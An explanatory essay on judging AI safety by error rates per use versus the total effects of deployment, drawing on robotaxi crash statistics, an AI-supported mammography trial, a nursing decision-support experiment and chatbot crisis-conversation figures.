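# Judging AI safety by error rates per use or by the effects of a whole deployment

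## Two ways to ask whether an AI system is safe

People judge the safety of an AI system in two main ways. They can compare how often it fails at a task with how often people fail at the same task, or they can ask how wide use of the system affects people, institutions and the total amount of harm. The two methods often give the same answer, but a system can pass the first test and fail the second. Self-driving taxis are the clearest example.

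Waymo reports that its robotaxis crash less often per mile than human drivers. For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary cab, that rate is almost all that matters. A city council deciding whether to admit ten thousand robotaxis wants to know whether fewer people in the city will be hurt. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that robotaxis will be safer on each trip, but does not conclude that road deaths will fall, because people may ride more.

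A *per-use comparison* judges safety by comparing a system's failures per mile, case or task with a *human baseline*, the failure rate of a stated group of people doing the same task under comparable conditions. A *whole-deployment assessment* judges safety by comparing the world with the system in wide use to the world without it. The world without it is a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the deployment, which no one can observe. The two judgements therefore have different *estimands*, the exact quantities a study sets out to estimate. For the robotaxi, the per-use estimand is the difference between its crash rate and the human baseline. The whole-deployment estimand is the number of people hurt in the city over some years, minus the number who would have been hurt without the deployment.

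British law requires both kinds of assessment. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim at vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and also at roads that are safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim calls for a per-use comparison, with a demanding baseline that excludes the drunk and reckless drivers who lower the human average. The second calls for a whole-deployment assessment, but only of road safety, so it would not count other effects such as the loss of a city's bus routes. The inclusion of the second aim suggests that the drafters did not think the first guaranteed it. In June 2026 the government published draft principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026).

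### Total harm as a sum

One line of arithmetic holds both judgements:

H = V × r + S

H is the total harm in a stated place over a stated period. V is the number of uses, such as miles driven, scans read or essays marked. r is the average harm per use. S is the harm not tied to any single use.

A rough test for whether a harm belongs to r or S is whether it would still have happened without one particular use. If a robotaxi injures a pedestrian, the injury would not have happened without that drive, so it belongs to r. If a bus route closes because its riders have switched to robotaxis, it would still have closed if any one of those rides had not happened, so the harm to the passengers left without a bus belongs to S.

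Comparing two worlds means writing the sum twice. With 1 for the world that has the system and 0 for the world that does not, the change in total harm is

H₁ − H₀ = (V₁ × r₁ − V₀ × r₀) + (S₁ − S₀)

A per-use judgement compares the AI's r with the human r, holding V and S fixed. It also holds human ability fixed, because the human baseline describes people at the time they were measured. If all three stay fixed, replacing human uses with safer AI uses must lower H, so the two judgements must agree.

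A hypothetical example shows how total injuries can rise even when robotaxis are safer per mile than human drivers. People in a city drive 1,000 million miles a year and suffer 2 injuries per million miles, or 2,000 in total. If robotaxis that cause 1 injury per million miles take over 200 million of those miles, injuries fall to 1,800. If the robotaxis also drive 300 million miles on trips that nobody used to make, injuries rise to 2,100. If there are no extra trips, but the remaining human drivers get out of practice and their rate rises to 2.3 injuries per million miles, the total is 2,040. In all three cases, the robotaxis' injury rate is half the original human rate.

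V changes when people use more of something. *Induced demand* is extra use that occurs because a service has become cheaper, easier or safer. It applies to more than cars. For example, a clinic that can have a scan read for pennies will probably order more scans.

Human ability changes through *deskilling*, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool. Deskilling affects the sum in two ways, because people who have lost the skill do worse when they work alone and are also worse at catching the system's mistakes.

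The average r can shift as the system changes or as people put it to new uses. It also doesn't show how failures are spread. A thousand failures in one afternoon may do far more damage than a thousand on separate days, even though the average is the same. *Correlated failures* are failures that tend to happen together because the uses share a model, supplier or trigger. Zipper recounts that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos froze in place and jammed major intersections. Part of the harm from a citywide jam belongs in S, because it comes from many cars stopping at once and not just from the delay each car causes the drivers behind it.

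Induced demand and deskilling are both *second-order effects*: changes in behaviour, skill or institutions that come from a system's use rather than from an error in any single use. Other effects contribute directly to S. *Dependence* is reliance on a system that makes stopping or overruling it costly or hard. For example, a hospital that has let its radiologists go cannot easily switch off the software that replaced them. A *spillover* is an effect of one person's or group's use on people who do not use the system, or on later decisions, as when an employer no longer trusts essays, even from a student who writes every one unaided. The largest-scale effect is *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI takes over the work that gave people that influence. This could happen even if every task went well and r stayed close to zero.

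These terms do not necessarily count against the system. Riders may give up motorcycles for robotaxis, and human drivers may behave better among cautious cars. V can also rise for good reasons, such as when blind passengers add miles because they can now go out alone. H includes only harm, so anyone who uses the sum has to weigh the benefits separately, and those benefits may justify a larger H.

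### Deaths per mile and deaths per resident

Road-safety experts have argued for decades over the first half of this sum, V × r. In Planetizen's *A New Traffic Safety Paradigm*, the transport researcher Todd Litman calculates total crashes by multiplying the crash rate per distance by the distance each person travels, which is the same product for one resident. Deaths per mile is r alone. Deaths per resident is V × r divided by the population, so it rises when people drive more, even if each mile stays equally dangerous.

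American road deaths between the wars show that harm per use can fall while total harm rises. According to the Federal Highway Administration's official table, *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), deaths per 100 million miles driven fell by a third between 1923 and 1937, from 21.02 to 14.00. Miles driven more than tripled over the same period, so annual deaths more than doubled, from 17,870 to 37,819. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* dates the first estimate of miles driven to 1923 and the peak in deaths per resident to 1937.

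The choice between counting total road deaths and using a rate was partly political. Streetsblog's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter-of-Fact* (2015) describes research by Itai Vardi of Boston University into how Americans came to accept road deaths as normal. Newspapers in the early 1920s printed totals, but car makers preferred a rate, which let them point to improvement while driving spread. In 1924 a national safety conference under Herbert Hoover, then Commerce Secretary, adopted the motor industry's measure, deaths per vehicle. Federal agencies later took up deaths per mile, in part, Vardi argues, because it helped them show that their programmes were working. One agency update declared 1992, when 39,250 people died, the best year ever on a per-mile basis.

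The rate can be a good measure even though the industry liked it. The National Academies' *World and U.S. Safety Trends*, a chapter from a study of what the United States could learn from safer countries, makes a decent case for it. Road users expect the authorities to provide safe roads, and deaths per mile measures the risk they run. Most of the tools road authorities have act on the rate, so the rate shows whether those tools worked. The countries that cut their deaths most did so by making each mile safer, not by driving less.

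Critics quoted by the National Academies reply that using a per-mile measure implicitly weighs deaths against time saved. The measure also misses the benefit of moving people from cars to public transport, which cuts deaths without making car travel safer per mile. An OECD working group noted that the measure in effect gives each death less weight whenever travel increases.

In its defence, the chapter concedes that few people would want health policy to aim at fewer deaths per cigarette. This concession is a fair guide to when each measure applies. Deaths per cigarette is an absurd target because the problem is how much people smoke, which policy can change. A highway engineer has little say over how much people drive, so reducing deaths per mile is a sensible goal. An AI developer improving a diagnostic tool is often in the engineer's position. But a school authority deciding whether to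 give every pupil a chatbot is choosing the amount of use, V, so it needs to know more than the error rate per answer.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) gives American road death rates for 2024 of 1.19 per 100 million miles and 11.5 per 100,000 people. Since 1937, the rate per mile has fallen by a factor of more than eleven, but the rate per person has fallen by a factor of less than three. Zipper (2026), in *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric*, notes that the American death rate per person is more than twice that of Australia or South Korea. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon who studies self-driving cars, told Zipper that "civilized countries" count deaths per capita.

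Counting per resident accounts for V but not S. Vardi complained that an insurer's 1933 chart of the causes of road deaths omitted the growing reliance on cars at the expense of other forms of transport. No death rate would show that shift either, whatever its denominator.

### Harm without an accident

For AI, the idea behind S goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to do damage, as with faked video. The paper added *structural risk*, which is harm that arises when a technology changes people's environment and incentives, even if nothing malfunctions and nobody misuses it.

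Their historical example is the European railway network before 1914. On one reading of how the First World War began, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains ran as their builders intended. Similarly, AI could improve data analysis and let one state track another's hidden nuclear missiles. Fearing that it could lose them, the second state would come under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and a war that followed might not involve any AI system.

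Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the categories by what change would have prevented the harm. A more careful engineer might have prevented the accident, and stopping one malicious person might have prevented the misuse. With structural risk, changing any one person's behaviour barely changes the danger. This is similar to the test of taking away one use, but applied to people.

Accidents and misuse therefore fall mostly under V × r, and structural harm mostly under S, though structural pressures can also raise r, the harm per use. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The death counts towards r, although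 much of its cause lay in career and market pressure.

The category is easier to illustrate than to measure. Historians still dispute the railway story, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the missile scenario is. In 2023, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a plan for evaluation in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They started from a lesson of safety engineering. Hazardous industries used to check each component for ways it could fail and judge the whole system by the combined results. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues argued that this suits a contained process but does not work where software and people interact with a great deal of freedom.

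"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" proposes three layers of evaluation, each adding context. *Capability* evaluation tests the system and its technical parts in isolation. *Human interaction* evaluation studies what happens when particular people use the system for particular purposes. *Systemic impact* evaluation studies the system's effects on the society, economy and natural environment around it. In the paper's running example, misinformation, a capability test can show that a model tends to produce false statements. Finding out whether those statements deceive anyone takes a study of users, because it depends on who reads them and whether the application labels them. Neither method will show whether public trust in the media declines, because that depends on norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers.

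A capability test gives an early hint about r in the sum. Studies of interaction give an estimate of r closer to its value in practice, and can pick up changes in human skill. Evaluators can observe V and S mainly at the systemic layer, where an effect too small to detect in any one person can also become visible across a population. This matching of terms to layers is approximate, and Weidinger and colleagues say that the boundaries between layers are gradual. They do not rank the layers, and they note that evaluators can work on all of them at once.

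Researchers still use the scheme. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), on disagreement among the people who label training data, restates it in full. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) similarly distinguish a model's primary effects, which are its immediate outputs, from the secondary and tertiary effects that build up as people and organisations adapt to it. Their example is psychological harm among people who rely too heavily on chatbots, which they trace to a pattern of conversations over time rather than to any single output. Removing any one exchange would not prevent this harm, so it belongs in S even when it affects only one person.

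The systemic layer is the hardest to evaluate. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the systems around an AI product are complex and noisy, and that the product's direct effects on them may stay unknown until after release. They suggest that evaluators can get a first indication of these effects before release from forecasts and the record of comparable technologies.

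## Comparing an AI system's error rate with a human baseline

A per-use comparison sets an AI system's number of failures per use against the same rate for humans. Most of the work is making the counts comparable, because police forces, hospitals and companies keep their records for other reasons. Robotaxis are the most complete example, since Waymo publishes its crash list, mileage and human baseline for anyone to download.

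Waymo's September 2026 update covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) led with the most striking figure, but the figure for crashes that injured anyone is more reliable because it is based on far more crashes. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes.

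Those numbers are enough to recover both rates. If 841 crashes are 82.1% of the human total, the human total is 841 / 0.821, or about 1,024. Waymo's own total is then 1,024 − 841 = 183. Per million miles, that gives

human baseline = 1,024 / 271.3 ≈ 3.77

Waymo = 183 / 271.3 ≈ 0.67

Waymo compared the 183 crashes that happened with an estimate of 1,024 had people been driving, so most disputes about the result concern how it made that estimate.

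### From police records to a baseline

Comparing error rates requires deciding what counts as a failure. Operators of driverless cars have had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas a human driver's scrape enters the records only if somebody calls the police. Comparing these records directly would make robotaxis look very unsafe. Waymo therefore concentrates on outcomes that both sets of records capture fairly well: any injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death.

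The comparison includes crashes regardless of who caused them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and judged it unlikely that the company could have prevented most of them. But excluding such crashes would make the robotaxis look safer than they are, because a car that brakes unexpectedly can cause a collision for which the driver behind is legally at fault.

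*Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened, here miles driven. Its unit has to match the unit in which failures are counted. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate instead would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are. Waymo pools data from every version of its driverless software, which enlarges the sample but makes the rate an average across versions, weighted towards recent ones.

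Matching the human baseline to the conditions in which the AI system drives makes a large difference. Waymo's baseline leaves out motorways, covers only the counties where its cars operate, and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most. The human injury-crash rate is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 would be 66% lower than the Phoenix rate but 90% lower than the San Francisco rate. The match is still imperfect because the public mileage data are annual averages and do not show how much people drive late at night, when crashes are more common.

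The human count also needs a correction for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo scales up the recorded number. The corrected rate of 3.77 therefore implies a recorded rate of about 2.6. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The last step is to allow for chance, since the same cars on the same streets could easily have had 170 or 200 crashes instead of 183. When events are rare and independent, the standard deviation of the count is roughly its square root, here 13.5, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction. This gives 156 to 210 crashes, or 0.58 to 0.77 per million miles, which is a reduction of 80% to 85%. Waymo uses a more exact version of the same calculation. The interval covers only chance in the crash count, and an error in the baseline can easily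 have a larger effect. Dropping the under-reporting correction lowers the estimated reduction to 74%, well outside the interval.

### The insurers' count

In July 2026 researchers at IIHS, the road-safety institute that American car insurers fund, reached a similar answer by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed from the robotaxi total the crashes that an ordinary driver would never have reported, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total.

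Researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents off public roads, incidents with a human driving, and incidents that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They then read the written accounts of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

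Those 64 crashes occurred over 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding motorways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The Waymo rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), or 68% lower.

Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in crashes that caused injury, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but the underlying rates differ widely. The institute puts the human baseline at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's rate at 0.28, while Waymo's own figures are 3.77 and 0.67. The institute's rates are low by design because they omit crashes that nobody reports. The percentages can still agree because a method that lowers both rates in the same proportion doesn't change their ratio. But the number of crashes avoided depends on the rates themselves. A million robotaxi miles avoid 3.1 injury crashes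 on Waymo's figures and 1.2 on the institute's. A whole-deployment assessment has to multiply by the amount of use, so whoever makes one has to choose between these sets of rates or find something better.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that reading crash accounts and guessing what a reasonable person would do is subjective. They checked their guesses by looking for signs that the police had become involved, which they found in 68% of the crashes they had marked as reportable and 16% of the others. The comparison is weaker on geography, because Waymo operated roughly within the city of San Francisco during the study, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. That may partly explain why the reduction for San Francisco was only 35%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

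Nearly half the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82%.

The study covers only Waymo because no other company published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, Waymo's main competitor at the time, had 50 crashes that met the same criteria, but outsiders cannot tell whether that was high or low for the distance its cars drove. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but warns that current data collection would not be enough to monitor a large expansion.

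### Which humans?

Both studies are relevant to *positive risk balance*, a standard that requires a system to cause less harm than the humans it replaces but does not specify which humans those are.

Waymo and IIHS both use everyone who drives in the area as their human baseline, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. This baseline is sensible for estimating how robotaxis change current road safety, but it is low for deciding how well a machine ought to drive. Fitzgerald (2026) argues in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* that "safer than humans" is better than nothing but still unacceptable as a standard.

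British law and Philip Koopman instead use a careful and competent driver as the baseline. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter in judging a single crash. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. A Waymo braked but hit the child, who had minor injuries and walked away. Waymo argued that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. If so, the car did well by the standard of the average driver. But a careful driver who saw a crossing guard, double-parked cars and children on the pavement would have slowed down before anyone ran out, so the car failed by that standard if it had not done the same.

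A baseline crash rate for careful drivers is hard to calculate because no one records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the road, but only in simulated conflicts. As a partial solution, *Better Than Whom?* proposes that regulators specify in advance the places where a car must show extra caution, such as school zones and roadworks.

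Data exist for some stricter baselines. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general. The reduction was still 90% when the robotaxis were compared only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment.

### Three crashes in New York

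Robotaxis compete most directly with taxis and Ubers, so there is a good argument for comparing them with people who drive for a living. Open Plans, a New York group that campaigns for less driving, and a research programme at Hunter College made this comparison in July 2026. They reported that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's for-hire vehicles. Open Plans' *NEW STUDY* gave more prominence to crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where Waymo's national rate appeared to be one and a half times the for-hire rate. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reported that this claim was based on 16 such crashes for the for-hire fleet and three for Waymo.

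A reply in City Journal, an American policy magazine, gave the distances. Waymo had three crashes in 220 million miles, or 0.014 per million, and the for-hire fleet had 16 in 1,750 million, or 0.009 per million. If both fleets were equally dangerous, Waymo's expected share of the 19 crashes, based on distance, would be about two, and it would have three or more by chance over a third of the time. The intervals published in the original report also overlapped widely. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that one of the three crashes involved an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco. A Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit the queue and killed a person in another car, which then bumped the Waymo.

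The larger problem was the definition of a failure. City Journal noted that New York as a whole had about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one, whereas the for-hire fleet had 16 serious crashes in total and 15 fatal ones. The taxi regulator's category probably covered only life-threatening or permanently disabling injuries, while the citywide category also included fractures and concussions. If for-hire vehicles had the same ratio of serious to fatal crashes as the rest of the city, they would have had about 190 serious crashes, and Waymo's rate would be about one-eighth of theirs.

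The researchers retracted the safety analysis within three weeks, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. According to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026), their revised report found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet and 87% fewer serious or fatal crashes. The 87% figure is very close to City Journal's rough correction.

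Comparing robotaxis with professional drivers was still a reasonable idea, and Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* continues to recommend that New York require the comparison before licensing any operator. Waymo also passes that test on the revised figures. The comparison's remaining weakness is that Waymo drove its miles in other cities. New York's streets are slower and more crowded, and no one has yet counted driverless crashes there.

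### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo does not report a separate rate for deaths, because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. The obstacle is the same for any rare failure. Suppose a system fails with probability p at each use, and the uses are independent. The chance of getting through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To find the 95% upper bound, take the value of p at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

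e^(−pn) = 0.05

pn = ln 20 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand uses without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper's article on robotaxis, puts the American death rate at 1.26 per 100 million miles, or about one death for every 80 million miles. The upper bound of 3/n falls to that rate when n is about 240 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.06 per million miles. Their human baseline was 0.02 per million miles, so Waymo's record was still compatible with a fatal-crash rate nearly three times the human one.

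Waymo's cars have since been involved in fatal crashes, so 3/n no longer applies. City Journal counts two in 220 million miles, the one at the San Francisco red light and another in which a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo and a different vehicle then struck the rider. With two events, the upper bound rises to about 6.3/n, or 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The Argument calculates that human drivers are involved in about 1.8 over the same distance. Waymo's observed rate of 0.9 is half of that, but its true rate could still be higher than the human rate.

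Mismatched units can also distort this comparison. The Argument found that Zipper had compared deaths per mile of human driving with Waymo's involvements in fatal crashes per mile. Many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle, and each vehicle counts as one involvement, so counting involvements generally makes driving look more dangerous than counting deaths does.

The Argument's main advice is to judge safety by outcomes that are common enough to count, rather than by deaths. A car that hits far fewer pedestrians and sets off far fewer airbags will very probably kill fewer people. That inference assumes that whatever prevents common crashes also prevents deadly ones. The assumption has decent support, because the leading causes of fatal crashes include speeding, drinking and distraction, and Waymo's software is not prone to them. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in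 Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence that deaths will fall, but they cannot replace a measured death rate.

### A randomised comparison

Robotaxi studies need so many adjustments because nobody assigns car journeys to robots or people at random. Medical researchers can randomise. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, software sorted the scans into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Randomisation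 gave the two groups nearly the same mix of ages and risks, and both had the same follow-up, so the researchers did not need to reconstruct a baseline afterwards.

The study measured a failure that matters to patients, the *interval cancer*, which is a cancer that screening missed and that was found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group as about 53,000 women, so the comparison is between roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without.

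Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand, in this case 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. But the interval also extends above 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer described the result as a 12% reduction.

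The evidence of improvement is the share of cancers caught. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers in its group, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. These results are for Swedish practice, and the human baseline would be different in countries where one radiologist normally reads each scan.

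### The AI alone, the person alone and the two together

The Swedish trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it did not measure how often the software itself was wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software alone on 115,973 mammograms from British screening services. The software detected 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan. It was slightly worse at clearing healthy women, at 94.3% against 95.2%. The detection percentages are probably lower than in Sweden because 39 months of follow-up added more cancers that surfaced later. When the researchers connected the software to 12 working clinics, they had to recalibrate its threshold for flagging a scan because the scans differed too much from the earlier ones.

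Even with good figures for the software alone and the radiologist alone, nobody could calculate the error rate of the pair. A made-up example shows why. A nurse working alone misjudges 10% of cases and a warning system misjudges 5%. If the nurse caught the system's mistakes as reliably as she judges other cases, only 0.5% would get past both. But suppose that she goes along with the system in 60% of the cases where it is wrong, and errs in 2% of the cases where it is right. The pair then misjudges

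0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%

of cases. That is nearly ten times the hoped-for rate and hardly better than the system with no nurse at all.

Experiments suggest that people are swayed this much. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, study people and AI in settings where mistakes can kill. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes one of their experiments, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant giving high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest. Some cases came without AI help, and others came with a predicted risk of emergency, notes highlighting the relevant vital signs, or both.

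Participants did 53% to 67% better than unaided when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of about 100% means that participants could no longer tell the two kinds of patient apart, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the wrong ones. The misleading predictions often came on cases that the nurses found easy without help. Adding the explanatory notes to a prediction made no significant difference.

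The experiment shows that performance with AI varies far more with the quality of the AI's advice than an average would suggest. The researchers' method, *Joint Activity Testing*, therefore measures people and AI together and reports separate results for cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. The results do not show that the warning system did harm on average, because that depends on how often it misleads, and the researchers deliberately included cases where it performed badly. Most participants were students, and ten cases are too few to reveal whether long use weakens a nurse's own skill.

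A robotaxi's crash rate also reflects the combined performance of the car and its remote staff. When one of Waymo's cars meets a confusing situation, it can contact these staff for information, and the published rate includes the effect of their help, good or bad. The rate might therefore change if the staffing changed.

### What a per-use comparison can settle

Despite these difficulties, outsiders can check a per-use comparison and correct it more quickly than most claims about an AI system's effect on society. Two teams counted Waymo's injury crashes in different ways and found reductions within a percentage point of each other. Critics found the New York error within weeks because they could look up the crashes and the definitions.

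The method is also much better at proving a system dangerous than at proving it safe. A robotaxi fleet needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that its rate of fatal crashes is no higher than that of human drivers. But if a new company's cars were in three fatal crashes in their first 10 million miles, a regulator could act at once. Human drivers are in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, so their chance of three or more in 10 million miles is less than one in a thousand. Failing the comparison is close to decisive, since a system that does more harm at each use will do more harm in total unless it reduces use or brings some large benefit elsewhere.

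When an AI system does better than the human baseline, there is some pressure to deploy it quickly. If robotaxi miles replace human ones, every million miles of delay would mean 3.1 more injury crashes on Waymo's figures, or 1.2 on the institute's. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. *Better Than Whom?* treats this as the hardest objection to any standard above the average driver, because a stricter standard leaves drunk and exhausted people at the wheel for longer.

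The essay also replies that this argument would justify releasing any car that beat the average, however carelessly it behaved around children, and few regulators would accept that. The reply is fair, but its weight depends on how much safer than people the system already is. Suppose that a year's delay would let Waymo halve its present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The delay would add 3.1 injury crashes per million miles for a year and prevent about 0.34 per million afterwards, so at constant mileage it would take nine years to break even. If a car had only just beaten the human average, at 3.5 against 3.77, and a year's delay would bring it down to 0.67, the crashes prevented would offset those added by the delay within five weeks of release.

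In both sums, a car released early never improves. If the company can upgrade its cars on the road as fast as it could have improved them in testing, waiting gains nothing, and the case for early release holds even for the mediocre car. The case is much weaker if early approval removes the company's reason to improve them.

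## What an average error rate hides

Even if the amount of use stays fixed and nothing else in society changes, an average error rate leaves out how many people a system fails, who they are, and whether one failure makes others more likely.

### Small shares of large numbers

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI gave no user total, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* used a figure of roughly 800 million weekly users, which puts the number at about 1.2 million people a week.

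Many of those 1.2 million people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and the figure does not measure how well it answered them. A bad answer could matter most to this group, but they barely affect an average over all users. Suppose a chatbot answers everyone else perfectly but responds badly to one in ten of them. Its failure rate would be only 0.015% of weekly users, but 120,000 people a week would get a bad reply at a dangerous moment.

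Small detection errors can also distort estimates of rare events. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would account for a third of the 0.15%, or 400,000 people. Ratings of the replies are uncertain too, since the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. On a set of deliberately hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated grading found that 91% of the new model's replies met the company's standard, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that error rates on such cases do not represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give a valid estimate of how many people received substandard replies.

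For the same amount of use, the option with the lower failure rate per use also has fewer failures in total. The total still matters for decisions the comparison doesn't settle, such as how much to spend on the remaining failures and how many crisis counsellors a country needs.

### Who bears the harm

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Philip Koopman imagines that every American car becomes autonomous tomorrow and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding robotaxis that have just run red lights. Koopman, who wants robotaxis held to the standard of a careful driver, does not expect this to happen. He thinks the public would reject such cars with good reason, even though they pass the test of causing less harm than human drivers.

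An average can take account of who dies if some deaths are given more weight than others. If the death of a child on a crossing counts as w ordinary deaths, the robotaxi world scores 10,000w, while the human world stays close to 40,000 because human drivers kill few children in this way. A weight a little above four therefore makes the robotaxi world score worse. But anyone who adopts that weight has to use it elsewhere, and it would justify a road scheme that saved one such child but killed four other people. Koopman objects to any single weighted score because it lets the safety of one group outweigh the safety of another.

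A second, better fix is to compare the averages separately for each group. Robotaxis would then fail, because the death rate for children on crossings would have risen sharply. Koopman proposes something similar. He borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*, in which a design must meet a threshold on each of several requirements, and exceeding one threshold can't make up for missing another. Two of his requirements are that robotaxis do no worse than human drivers overall and that they don't substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users.

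Calculating a separate average for each group makes a false alarm more likely. If a regulator tests 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The regulator would need to name the groups in advance and decide how large an increase counts as substantial. Small groups may have too few crashes to support any conclusion.

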